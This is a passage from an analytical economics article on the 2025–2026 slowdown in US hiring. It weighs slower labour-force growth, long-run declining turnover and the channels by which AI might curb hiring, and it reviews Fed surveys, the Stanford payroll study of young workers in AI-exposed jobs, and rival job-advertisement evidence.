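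By April Waller had changed position on supply. In *One Transitory Shock After Another*, Waller (2026) described the earlier worry as "softening labor demand relative to supply", but now put labour-force growth at about zero and said that even several months of job losses might not signal a recession. Waller still considered the market vulnerable, because unemployed people were finding jobs more slowly and employers might start laying people off after another shock. Unemployment has since fallen, which means job growth has exceeded breakeven. Demand was weak relative to supply in 2025, but the balance shifted in 2026 without much improvement in hiring.

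### The long decline in turnover

In an August 2026 commentary, Bruce Fallick of the Cleveland Fed argues that low hires, quits and layoffs probably continue a decades-long decline in labour-market fluidity, the rate at which people move between jobs and in and out of work. This explanation does not depend on weak demand or a shrinking labour force.

JOLTS goes back only to the end of 2000, so Fallick uses two other sources to trace hires and separations from the mid-1990s. One combines household-survey data on people entering and leaving employment with estimates of how many people move directly between employers. The other is the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Both show hires and separations declining since at least the mid-1990s. Neither distinguishes quits from layoffs, so they cannot show whether each of the two fell.

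Fallick cites other research that finds similar declines in changes of occupation, moves to other parts of the country, short-lived jobs, and the rate at which jobs shift between workplaces. In 2016, Raven Molloy and three co-authors combined several of these measures and dated the start of the decline to the early 1980s or possibly earlier. The decline affected many kinds of workers and industries. They and other researchers attribute perhaps half of it to changes in the population, mainly ageing and more education. The causes of the rest are not well understood.

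An ageing workforce reduces turnover because young people try several jobs, while older workers have usually found one that suits them and have more to lose by leaving. More educated workers also tend to stay longer with an employer. If workers under 35 change jobs twice as often as older ones, hiring falls as the younger group's share of the workforce shrinks, even if people of each age change jobs as often as before.

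### How much of the fall in hiring can they explain?

Slower labour-force growth has only a small direct effect on the hires rate. If separations stay the same, each job the economy no longer needs to add means one fewer hire. Wolfers puts normal breakeven growth in past decades at about 100,000 jobs a month. A drop from 100,000 to 25,000 lowers the hires rate by about 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the difference between 2019 (3.9%) and October 2026 (3.4%). Even if each new job led to two hires, the effect would be only 0.1 points.

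The drop in immigration also came too late to have started the fall in hiring. The hires rate fell from an average of 4.2% in 2022 to 3.3% in January 2025. For much of that time, very high immigration was rapidly increasing the supply of workers, and the Dallas Fed estimates that breakeven growth peaked at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023. The later drop in immigration can help explain why unemployment stayed low, as the Chicago Fed's model of labour-supply shocks also suggests.

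Slow job finding and slow pay growth also suggest that workers have not become scarce. Mercan expected lower immigration to push up wages, but Lichtenberg quotes Daniel Zhao of Glassdoor as saying that pay growth in the year to November was the slowest since May 2021.

One reply is that slower labour-force growth need not make workers scarce. Wolfers argues that immigrants spend money as well as work, so when fewer arrive, employers need fewer workers to serve them. Krugman (2026), in *Demography, Deportations and the Trump Stall*, notes that employment has grown by almost exactly as much as the labour force since 1948. On this view, slower population growth makes the labour market smaller but not necessarily tighter, so it need not raise pay. Some industries that rely on immigrants, such as construction and care for the elderly, may still run short of workers.

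The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs supports the view that job growth is low mainly because the labour force is growing slowly. Retirement and errors in population estimates have little effect on this share. It was 80.7% in November, the same as in January 2025, even though employers had added very few jobs in between. A general shortage of jobs should have pushed it down. But the share does not measure how long people search for work, so those without jobs may still be struggling to find them.

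Fallick's account is better at explaining slow job finding, since fewer departures leave fewer jobs for unemployed people to fill. But ageing cannot be the main reason job finding fell after 2023, because San Francisco Fed economists found that nearly all of the fall among unemployed people occurred within age and education groups.

Ageing is also too slow to explain the sharp drop in hiring after 2022. The median age of the US population rose from 32.9 in 1990 to 39.1 in 2024, or by about one year every five and a half years. The best defence of Fallick's account is that 2022 is the wrong starting point, because the rush to hire after the pandemic temporarily hid the trend. From 2019 to October 2026, the fall is smaller, at 0.5 percentage points over nearly seven years.

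The breakdown of that smaller fall favours Fallick's explanation. Between 2019 and October 2026, the monthly quits rate fell from 2.3% to 2.1% and the layoff rate from 1.2% to 1.0%, together accounting for about 0.4 of the 0.5 points. If weak demand were the main cause, layoffs should have risen as quits fell. The split is approximate because the rates are rounded and October is a single month. Labour hoarding could also explain the lower layoff rate, although it should fade as the economy recovers.

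The long decline in turnover is only a partial explanation, because its own causes are only half known. It began decades before generative AI, so AI cannot have started it, but AI or something else could still have contributed to the further fall since 2019. The next few years should provide a clearer test. If Fallick is right, the hires rate will stay well below 3.9% even if unemployment falls further. A return to the 2019 rate would suggest that the causes were temporary.

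## How AI could reduce hiring without layoffs

Ageing and slower population growth explain only part of the fall in hiring, and AI could account for some of the rest. It could reduce hiring without causing layoffs because it usually takes over some of a job's tasks, not the whole job. Athreya (2026), in *AI's Impact on Labor and Hiring*, suggests thinking of each job as a "bundle of tasks". Suppose five clerks each spend a fifth of their week typing in invoices, and software takes over that task. The firm now has only enough work for four people, but all five still have most of their old work, so there is no obvious person to lay off. If one of them resigns, the other four can do the remaining work, and the firm doesn't need to hire a replacement.

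### Not replacing people who leave

If AI lets four clerks do the work of five, a firm can leave the fifth job empty when a clerk leaves. It then has one fewer opening and makes one fewer hire, without a layoff, and its productivity rises. Axios' *AI helps explain why companies aren't hiring — or firing* describes a similar case at Hubstaff, a software company. Hubstaff has hired nobody for customer support since 2024, because a chatbot can handle about 70% of basic problems such as password resets. The company is still growing because other departments are hiring.

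Leaving jobs empty can shrink a department within a few years, but it cannot explain most of the national fall in hiring. Each job left empty lowers employment by one. If this were the only reason the hires rate fell from 3.9% to 3.4%, employment growth would be about 6 percentage points a year lower than in 2019. Employment grew by only about 3% even in the boom of 2022, and it has not been shrinking nearly as fast as this would require.

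AI could keep hiring low for years without a collapse in employment only if it also reduced the number of people who leave their jobs. It could do this by shortening vacancy chains, since a firm that leaves a job empty does not poach a worker whose old employer would then need a replacement. Fear of AI could also discourage people from quitting. In MNI's *US Labor Market 'On Pause' Amid AI Uncertainty*, the economist Yongseok Shin of Washington University in St. Louis says that fears of AI-driven job losses underlie the unusually low quits rate. That is plausible, but workers who see little hiring have a good reason to stay in their jobs whatever they think of AI.

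### Growing without adding staff

AI could also let a firm take on more work without adding staff. Suppose a software company has 100 engineers and 10 leave each year. It also needs 10 more each year to keep up with sales, so it hires 20. If AI makes each engineer 10% more productive, a team of 100 can handle a year's growth, and the company hires only the 10 replacements. Hiring falls by half, but nobody is laid off and output still rises by 10%.

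Brian Elliott, who runs the firm Work Forward, told Axios that growing companies are hiring at about half their former rate, especially in engineering, and that hiring for customer support is often close to zero. This is one observer's impression, but a modest gain in productivity could produce a slowdown like this.

The same gain reduces hiring by a much smaller share where turnover is high. A restaurant chain with 100 staff that replaces 60 leavers a year and adds 10 jobs would cut its hires only from 70 to 60. Growth without new staff is therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall in hiring in retail, restaurants and hotels.

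A firm that becomes more productive may also grow faster. If AI lets each worker produce 10% more, and the firm uses the savings to cut prices and sells 10% more, it needs as many people as before. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told CNBC that AI reduces the number of people needed for a job but speeds up the business's growth, so the two effects "kind of net out". St. Louis Fed research quoted in TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* finds that AI lets firms "do more with the same workforce". Whether that lowers hiring depends on how much more customers want to buy.

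### Waiting to see what AI does to a job

An employer who doubts that a job will exist in its present form in two years has the same reason to delay hiring as one who is unsure about tariffs. Doubts about AI, however, concern particular occupations, so a hospital might postpone hiring billing clerks while still recruiting nurses. They may also last longer, because developers release new models every few months and employers may have to reassess what AI can do each time.

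Shin said in early 2026 that employers were slowing hiring because they felt AI's effects were coming, and that the pause could last "several months or even a year". He also thought no chief executive would want to be the first to call AI overblown and start hiring again. Hiring was still weak in October, but it would also have been weak if employers were waiting for other reasons.

Employers can delay hiring in anticipation of AI without using it. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, separates anticipation from adoption for this reason, and attributes much of the fall in job postings for occupations exposed to AI to anticipation. Firms that are only waiting should show no productivity gain from AI. They have to cover the work with existing staff or contractors, or leave it undone.

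### AI-written applications

AI can also slow hiring at firms that want to fill a job now. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them could do it well. Of those 20, 16 write a good application, and so do 16 of the other 80. Half of the good applications come from suitable people, so the employer needs to interview about two people to find one who is suitable. If AI helps all 100 applicants write a good application, only one in five good applications comes from a suitable person, and the employer needs about five interviews.

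AI also makes applications quicker to write, so people send more of them and employers take longer to sort through them. Jobs then stay open longer, which raises the number of openings even as hires fall. Some employers may respond by relying on referrals or by poaching people whose work they already know, which would make it even harder for unemployed people to get hired.

Revelio Labs finds that the number of job postings per hire has risen for six years and that more candidates complain that recruiters stop replying. It notes that these trends began before ChatGPT, so AI can at most have made an existing problem worse. Its headline figure, a 264% rise in postings per hire in a year, is also hard to believe, because hires per opening in JOLTS fell only slightly over the year to October 2026. Revelio Labs looks for hires in online profiles, so delays in updating those profiles would make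 recent postings appear to have led to fewer hires than they did.

AI-written applications have probably not had a large effect on job finding nationally, because the fall in openings per unemployed person is enough to explain the slowdown since early 2023. They may still be a serious problem in occupations where employers receive hundreds of online applications.

### AI investment that creates jobs

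AI may reduce hiring in offices, but building and equipping the data centres it runs on takes a lot of labour. Eight times a year, the Federal Reserve's *The Beige Book* (2026) summarises what businesses and other contacts tell the 12 regional Reserve Banks. In the edition of 2 September 2026, some districts reported strong demand for manufactured goods used in data centres, and some reported that data centres made up much of their non-residential construction. Skilled tradespeople and technical workers were hard to find, and large pay rises went most often to skilled workers in construction and manufacturing.

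A few companies do much of this spending. According to the New York Fed (2026), the largest US technology firms spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2025 than they earned from operations, for the first time. By contrast, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US executives and found that adoption at most firms consists mainly of subscriptions, with little new capital per worker. An insurer can therefore subscribe to software and hire fewer clerks, while the resulting demand for electricians arises at a building site in another state. The two effects partly cancel out in the national hires rate, so a small change in that rate does not prove that AI has had little effect.

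### What each channel predicts

The table compares these channels with two other possible causes, higher interest rates and general caution among employers. R marks a prediction that would also hold if higher interest rates were the cause, and C marks one that would also hold if general caution were the cause.

| | Openings | Hires | Layoffs | Quits | Productivity | Mix of occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
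| Not replacing leavers | Down (R, C) | Down (R, C) | No change | Down (R, C) | Up | Fewer jobs that AI can partly do |
| Growing without adding staff | Down (R, C) | Down (R, C) | No change | Down (R, C) | Up | Fewer new jobs that AI can partly do |
| Waiting to see what AI does | Down (R, C) | Down (R, C) | No change or down (C) | Down (R, C) | Little change (R, C) | Fewer hires in jobs AI might change |
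| AI-written applications | Up | Down (R, C) | No change or down (C) | Down (R, C) | Little change (R, C) | Fewer hires where most people apply online |
| AI investment | Up | Up | Down (C) | Up | Little change at first (R, C) | More building trades and technicians |
| *Higher interest rates* | Down | Down | Up | Down | Little change | Fewer jobs in construction and other industries that depend on borrowing |
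| *General caution* | Down | Down | Down | Down | Little change | Fewer hires in jobs that are costly to fill |

AI, interest rates or caution could each reduce openings, hires and quits. Low layoffs are evidence against interest rates being the only cause, but they do not help distinguish the effect of AI from that of caution. Employers waiting to see what AI does behave almost exactly like employers waiting for any other reason, except in which jobs they leave unfilled.

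Productivity should be more informative, but the strong growth that Warsh described could come from AI or from employers using their existing staff more fully. The mix of occupations would be the best test, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes JOLTS figures by industry rather than by occupation. The aggregate data therefore cannot show how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI.

The 2026 recovery also does not fit the simplest account of AI's effects. If employers responded to AI by not replacing workers who left, growing without new staff or waiting to hire, openings should have fallen. Instead, they rose while hires barely moved. Investment in AI or an ordinary recovery in demand could have raised openings enough to hide the reduction.

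### What employers say about AI and hiring

Each August the New York Fed asks firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they have used AI in the past six months and how it has affected their workforce. It does not count firms as AI users if they use it only to search for information. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 61% of service firms were using AI in August 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, and 51% of manufacturers, up from 26%. At the median service firm with AI, only 17% of workers use it.

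Just over a third of the service firms that used AI had retrained workers because of it, and far fewer had changed their hiring or laid people off. The table compares the 2025 and 2026 results with what firms expected in August 2025, as reported by Fortune (2025).

| Service firms using AI | Six months to August 2025 | Expected for the next six months | Six months to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
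| Laid off workers because of AI | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI | 12% | 23% | 15% |
| Hired more workers because of AI | 11% | 12% | 13% |

The firms were forecasting the six months to February 2026, which no survey covered, so the comparison is imperfect. But firms had overestimated layoffs before, too. HR Dive quotes the New York Fed's caution that about as many firms had expected to make layoffs in 2024, "when in fact very few did". Firms' forecasts are therefore poor evidence of how AI will affect employment.

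The reported cuts in hiring are also too rare to explain the national decline. About 61% of service firms use AI, and 15% of those say they hired fewer people because of it, which is about 9% of all service firms. Assuming these firms are of average size and typical of the whole country, hiring would be only about 9% lower even if they had all stopped hiring, while the national hires rate has fallen by 13% since 2019. Few of them can have stopped completely, and another 8% of service firms hired more people because of AI.

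But the survey counts a bank that hires 1,000 fewer people the same as a design studio that hires one more, so the numbers of jobs may not cancel out even though the shares of firms hiring fewer and more people are nearly equal. Fortune reported that the cuts in hiring in 2025 were concentrated in jobs that require a college degree. This fits the large fall in job finding among unemployed graduates better than it fits the decline in restaurants and shops.

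### Surveys from the rest of the country

A New York Fed study published on 8 October 2026 found that US small businesses using AI were significantly more likely than others to expect their employment and revenue to grow over the next year, even after accounting for location and the characteristics of firms and their owners. The data come from a survey of more than 6,500 small employers conducted from September to November 2025 and described in Fed Communities' *Key insights from the 2025 Small Business Credit Survey*.

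These results do not show that AI creates jobs, because ambitious owners may be more likely both to try new software and to plan to hire. Companies that Revelio Labs identifies as adopting AI have grown much faster than others since 2022, but they were already growing faster before they adopted it. The small-business study also found that the AI users most optimistic about revenue were those who had trouble using technology, which suggests that their optimism did not come from gains they had already made.

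Baslandze and colleagues got most of their 734 responses from chief financial officers in November and December 2025. In an early summary of the results, the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026) reported little evidence that AI had reduced employment or that firms expected it to do so soon. The May 2026 version of the study instead finds that companies expect small job losses on balance. Large companies plan to cut routine clerical jobs, while small ones plan to add technical jobs. If they follow these plans, total employment could change very little while clerks find it much harder to get work.

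Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, when about 70% of firms had adopted AI, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and reduce employment by 0.7%.

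A 0.7% cut in employment spread over 36 months would lower the monthly hires rate by about 0.02 percentage points. Even if vacancy chains doubled that effect, it would be less than a tenth of the fall in the hires rate since 2019. Employees at these firms expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%, so the two groups disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment.

### What the Federal Reserve's contacts report

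The clearest accounts of AI reducing hiring without layoffs come from the Beige Book. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Beige Book Report* (2026), firms that place IT workers said in October 2026 that AI was not causing layoffs but was "dampening the creation of new jobs". Ehsan (2026), in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*, notes that after AI raised their productivity, firms in five of the 12 districts had let staff numbers fall through attrition, delayed hiring or expected to create fewer jobs. Most districts still reported little or no change in overall employment.

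Reports of AI reducing hiring have become more common. In *A Beige Book Turning Point*, Sutherland traces them to April 2023, when some of the Federal Reserve's contacts had begun to use AI instead of hiring for certain professional jobs. By November 2025, a few firms said AI had replaced entry-level positions. These accounts show that some firms use AI in place of hiring, but not how much this reduces hiring overall. The Federal Reserve does not choose its contacts at random, and more of them may mention AI simply because it is widely discussed.

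The Federal Reserve's contacts also describe firms cutting back on hiring rather than laying off workers for reasons other than AI. In November 2025, more districts reported hiring freezes, attrition and hiring only to replace leavers than reported layoffs, according to Fortune. The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Report* (2026) for April said that uncertainty about the conflict in the Middle East was complicating firms' hiring decisions.

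### AI as an excuse

Some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. A chief executive whose sales are falling, or who hired too many people in 2021, may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. The hiring and layoff figures would then reflect the falling sales or earlier overhiring, while public announcements would overstate AI's role.

There is some indirect evidence that companies use AI as an excuse for job cuts. Charter, a publication about the workplace, contrasts mass job cuts such as those Jack Dorsey announced at the payments company Block with Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which only 5% of executives said AI had reduced their headcount, mostly by less than 5%, and 4% said it had increased it. But a few large companies can cut many jobs without changing such percentages much, so the contrast does not show that any particular company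 used AI as an excuse.

Executives have less reason to mislead in a research survey than in a statement to investors, though they may sincerely believe an explanation that is wrong. Many also cut staff for several reasons at once. In the October 2025 Beige Book, contacts attributed their staff cuts to weak demand, uncertainty and, in some cases, investment in AI. A better test of AI's role would be whether a company cut the jobs in which it was actually using AI, and whether the remaining staff maintained the same output.

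### Hires that nobody records

Surveys can also miss hiring that AI has prevented. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Baslandze and colleagues explain that asking executives directly avoids having to infer AI's effects from figures that other shocks also influence. But to say that AI reduced hiring, the executives themselves have to work out how many people their firm would have hired without it. A finance chief can count the posts that managers asked for and did not get, but not the requests that managers never made because their teams were keeping up with their work.

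The New York Fed's published hiring figures cover only firms that use AI. They exclude employers that have not adopted it but are postponing hires until its effects are clear. This is a serious gap because these employers may be reducing hiring more than those that have bought a few AI subscriptions.

Firms may also lose work because of AI that someone else uses. If a bank's chatbot halves the number of calls the bank sends to an outside call centre, the call centre will probably hire less and blame weak demand, and its managers may never learn that AI was the reason.

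## Whether AI-exposed jobs have fared worse than others

If AI is holding back hiring, jobs that AI can largely do should have fared worse than jobs it can barely help with. AI can do much more of a bookkeeper's work than a cook's. Researchers have therefore compared occupations by their exposure to AI. The best-known comparison shows a large gap for workers in their early twenties and no comparable gap for experienced workers. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI has caused.

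### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) mainly use scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. For these scores, GPT-4 rated each task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if halving it would also require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

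An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores. If a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the occupation scores 0.6. The Stanford economists then rank occupations by score and divide them into five groups, or quintiles.

These scores estimate what AI could do, while a measure from the AI company Anthropic also considers what people use AI for. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) uses this measure. A task's score depends on whether AI could in theory do most of it, whether it appears in a sample of real AI use, and whether people have AI do the task or only help with it. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 1, and 40% of workers are in occupations that score 0, while fewer than 10% are in those that score 0.4 or more.

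All such scores are rough. According to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), they vary substantially with the AI model that produces them. Most also give everyone in an occupation the same score, even though two employers may want different things from an accountant. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) instead scores each job advertisement from its text.

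A high exposure score does not mean that jobs will disappear, since firms that become more productive may sell more. Exposed jobs also differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with AI. In the Stanford study, college graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile. Anything else that hurt graduates or office workers after 2022 could therefore look like an effect of AI.

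### How an event study works

An event study compares two groups before and after an event, in this case the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Fed economists apply the method to online job advertisements. In simplified form, their equation is

ln *P*(*o*, *t*) = *a*(*o*) + *c*(*t*) + *g*(*t*) × *H*(*o*)

where *P* is the number of advertisements for occupation *o* in quarter *t*, and *H* is 1 for highly exposed occupations (those that score at least 0.2) and 0 for the rest. The term *a* captures lasting differences between occupations, since some always advertise more than others. The term *c* captures changes that affect all occupations equally, such as a national slowdown. What remains is *g*, the gap between the two groups compared with the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT. If advertisements fell by 20% in exposed occupations and by 10% in the others, the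 gap would be about 11%, because 0.8 ÷ 0.9 is 0.89.

Such a gap is evidence that AI caused the difference only if the two groups followed similar trends before the release, with *g* close to zero in every earlier quarter, and a lasting gap opened afterwards. If the groups were already drifting apart, the same cause may have continued to widen the gap after the release.

Even a gap that meets both conditions could come from another shock that hit exposed jobs harder at about the same time. The method also misses any effect AI has equally on both groups. For instance, if worries about AI made all employers more cautious, that effect would be part of *c*.

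### The Stanford payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payroll records from ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Large firms and manufacturers make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy, and shops, restaurants and hotels a smaller one.

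The August 2026 version of the study reports these changes in employment between November 2022 and June 2026:

| Group | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed quintile | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed quintiles | +10% |

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell to 89% of its starting level. If it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs, it would have risen to 110%, so it is 19% lower than it would have been (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The study also finds no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment has little effect on the total.

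The gap comes from fewer hires rather than more departures. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young workers, hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, while separations fell at least as much. This pattern would result if employers used AI in place of new hires but kept their existing staff. It may not hold everywhere, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

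Their most direct evidence that AI is responsible comes from data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people tend to have Claude do tasks for them, and showed no similar decline where people mostly use it as an aid. The link between having Claude do tasks and falling employment is steadily weaker for older workers.

### How well the gap holds up

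The researchers tested whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows how much worse 22- to 25-year-olds' employment did in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed, at firms observed since 2018:

| Difference between occupations controlled for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
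| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

An estimate less than about two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance, so the last two rows are weak evidence of any gap. How to interpret them depends on why graduates fared worse. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. If graduates suffered for another reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the truth. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

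Education probably doesn't explain the whole employment gap between the most and least exposed jobs. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young people's employment also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations does not eliminate the gap either.

The study does not fully meet the condition that more and less exposed jobs followed similar trends beforehand. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the fall had already reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The remaining 17 points or so took relative employment in the exposed jobs below its 2018–19 level. This further decline is therefore unlikely to be a simple return to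 normal, but the figures do not identify its cause.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP figure for the same period is 13.2 points. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of the difference, but the ADP figure may not apply to the whole economy.

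Earlier versions of the study compared workers within the same firm and reported a gap of 13%, and later 16%. The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the simpler measure that the researchers now prefer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, that the within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices. They present all their results as descriptive facts rather than estimates of what AI has caused.

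### What job advertisements show

The New York Fed economists find that job advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell relative to others, but that the decline began before 2022 and did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. The gap stopped growing after 2023. Their evidence therefore does not meet the first condition and gives little support to the second. They conclude that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not the main cause.

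They also found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations moved broadly in parallel. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

Other studies of job advertisements disagree on that point. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds that junior advertisements fell considerably more than senior ones in exposed occupations. But that gap opened in 2021–22 and did not change course when ChatGPT came out, and the paper attributes it to differences in how suitable jobs were for remote work. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) focuses on software developers and finds that junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, with a smaller decline in related technical occupations.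 An effect limited to a few occupations could easily be too small to detect in an average over all exposed jobs.

Graduates entering AI-exposed jobs used to find work faster than others but lost that advantage after 2022, according to research by Frank and colleagues described in The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline*. But for people who graduated in 2021 and 2022, conditions had started to get worse months before ChatGPT appeared.

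In the Federal Reserve Board study *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) compare employers by how much they use AI. They find no fall in total job advertisements at firms or in industries with higher AI adoption, and conclude that AI has not driven the national slowdown "even modestly". Because they count all of a firm's advertisements together, they could miss a shift from junior to senior jobs, or from clerks to engineers.

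### The interest-rate objection and the Stanford reply

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the Stanford economists mistook the effects of higher interest rates for those of AI. Both work for Google, which sells AI, but anyone with the data can check their argument. It has four main premises.

One argument against AI as the cause is that almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only released the interface that lets companies build ChatGPT into their own systems in March of that year, and it did not release a business version of ChatGPT until August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. It is hard to see how employers could have reorganised so much work so quickly.

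In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen largely concede this point. Once they control for changes that affect a whole firm, the gap becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

The second premise is that employers had cut back on hiring before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet use the same exposure scores as the Stanford study and find that job advertisements in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. A fall in employment from November could then be the delayed result of a hiring slowdown that started in the spring. The Stanford reply does not examine advertisements. Its within-firm results are consistent with an early slowdown but suggest that something else widened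 the gap from 2024.

The third premise is that exposed jobs are especially sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% of those in the least exposed quintile. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries among the most sensitive to the cost of capital.

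The Stanford economists answer with estimates by Zens and colleagues of how employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. On average, occupations more exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates. Construction workers, for example, are very sensitive to rates but have little exposure to AI. The most exposed young workers also did worse than average both in occupations that are sensitive to rates and in those that are not. This evidence is stronger than the industry comparisons because it measures each occupation's sensitivity directly instead of inferring it from the industry. However, the estimates do not distinguish young workers from old, and they come from before 2020, when rate rises mostly affected jobs through the production of goods, so they may understate how much the 2022 rises hurt technology and finance.

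Any slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, will show up mainly as a fall in the number of young workers. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hired nobody and laid nobody off for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. Older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would keep moving into them.

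In their August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where exposed and less exposed jobs rely on new entrants to a more similar degree. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. The ageing argument is also consistent with AI being a cause, because a hiring freeze caused by AI would shrink the youngest group in the same way. But it makes the lack of a gap among experienced workers weak evidence that employers are still equally keen to hire them.

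### Why payrolls and advertisements can disagree

The New York Fed economists report that the gap in job advertisements stopped growing after 2023, but the Stanford economists report that the gap in employment kept growing until at least June 2026. They can both be right, because advertisements lead to new hires, while payrolls include everyone hired over many years.

Suppose 100 young workers hold exposed jobs. Each year a quarter of them leave or grow too old for the group, and employers hire 25 to replace them. If employers cut hiring to 20 a year and keep it there, the number of young workers falls to 95 after one year, 91 after two, 88 after three and 86 after four. Employment keeps falling for years even though hiring dropped only once.

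This affects one of the Stanford economists' main arguments against the interest-rate explanation, that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. If a constant shortfall in hiring began in November 2022 and produced a 15% gap by July 2025, the example implies a gap of about 18% by June 2026. The actual gap was 19%. The widening since July 2025 therefore does not show that hiring in exposed jobs got worse. It does suggest that hiring in those jobs had still not caught up with hiring in other jobs, even though the Federal Reserve had been cutting rates since September 2024, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

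Data on job advertisements and data on employment can move in opposite directions, as they did early in the pandemic. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that advertisements fell more in exposed occupations than in others in early 2020. In the ADP data, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose at the same time, relative to their employment in other occupations. Employers of office staff probably stopped recruiting but kept their existing workers, who could work from home, while restaurants and shops laid people off.

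The two sources also define young workers differently. The payroll study classifies workers by age, while the studies of advertisements classify jobs by how senior they sound. If a firm advertises as many junior jobs as before but gives more of them to 30-year-olds with experience, the resulting fall in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds will not show up in the advertisement data. An advertisement may also lead to several hires or none. AI could raise the number of advertisements by making them easier to write, including for jobs that employers are in no hurry to fill.

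### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Exposure scores show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Researchers can compare firms that adopt AI with those that do not, but the two groups may have differed before any of them adopted it.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) offers the best solution to this problem so far. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The firms already used GitHub to manage their code and regularly reviewed their contracts with the company. Buying Copilot was easier during a review because the firm's lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers were already involved. Firms had fixed their review schedules before Copilot existed, so the dates should be unrelated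 to their hiring plans.

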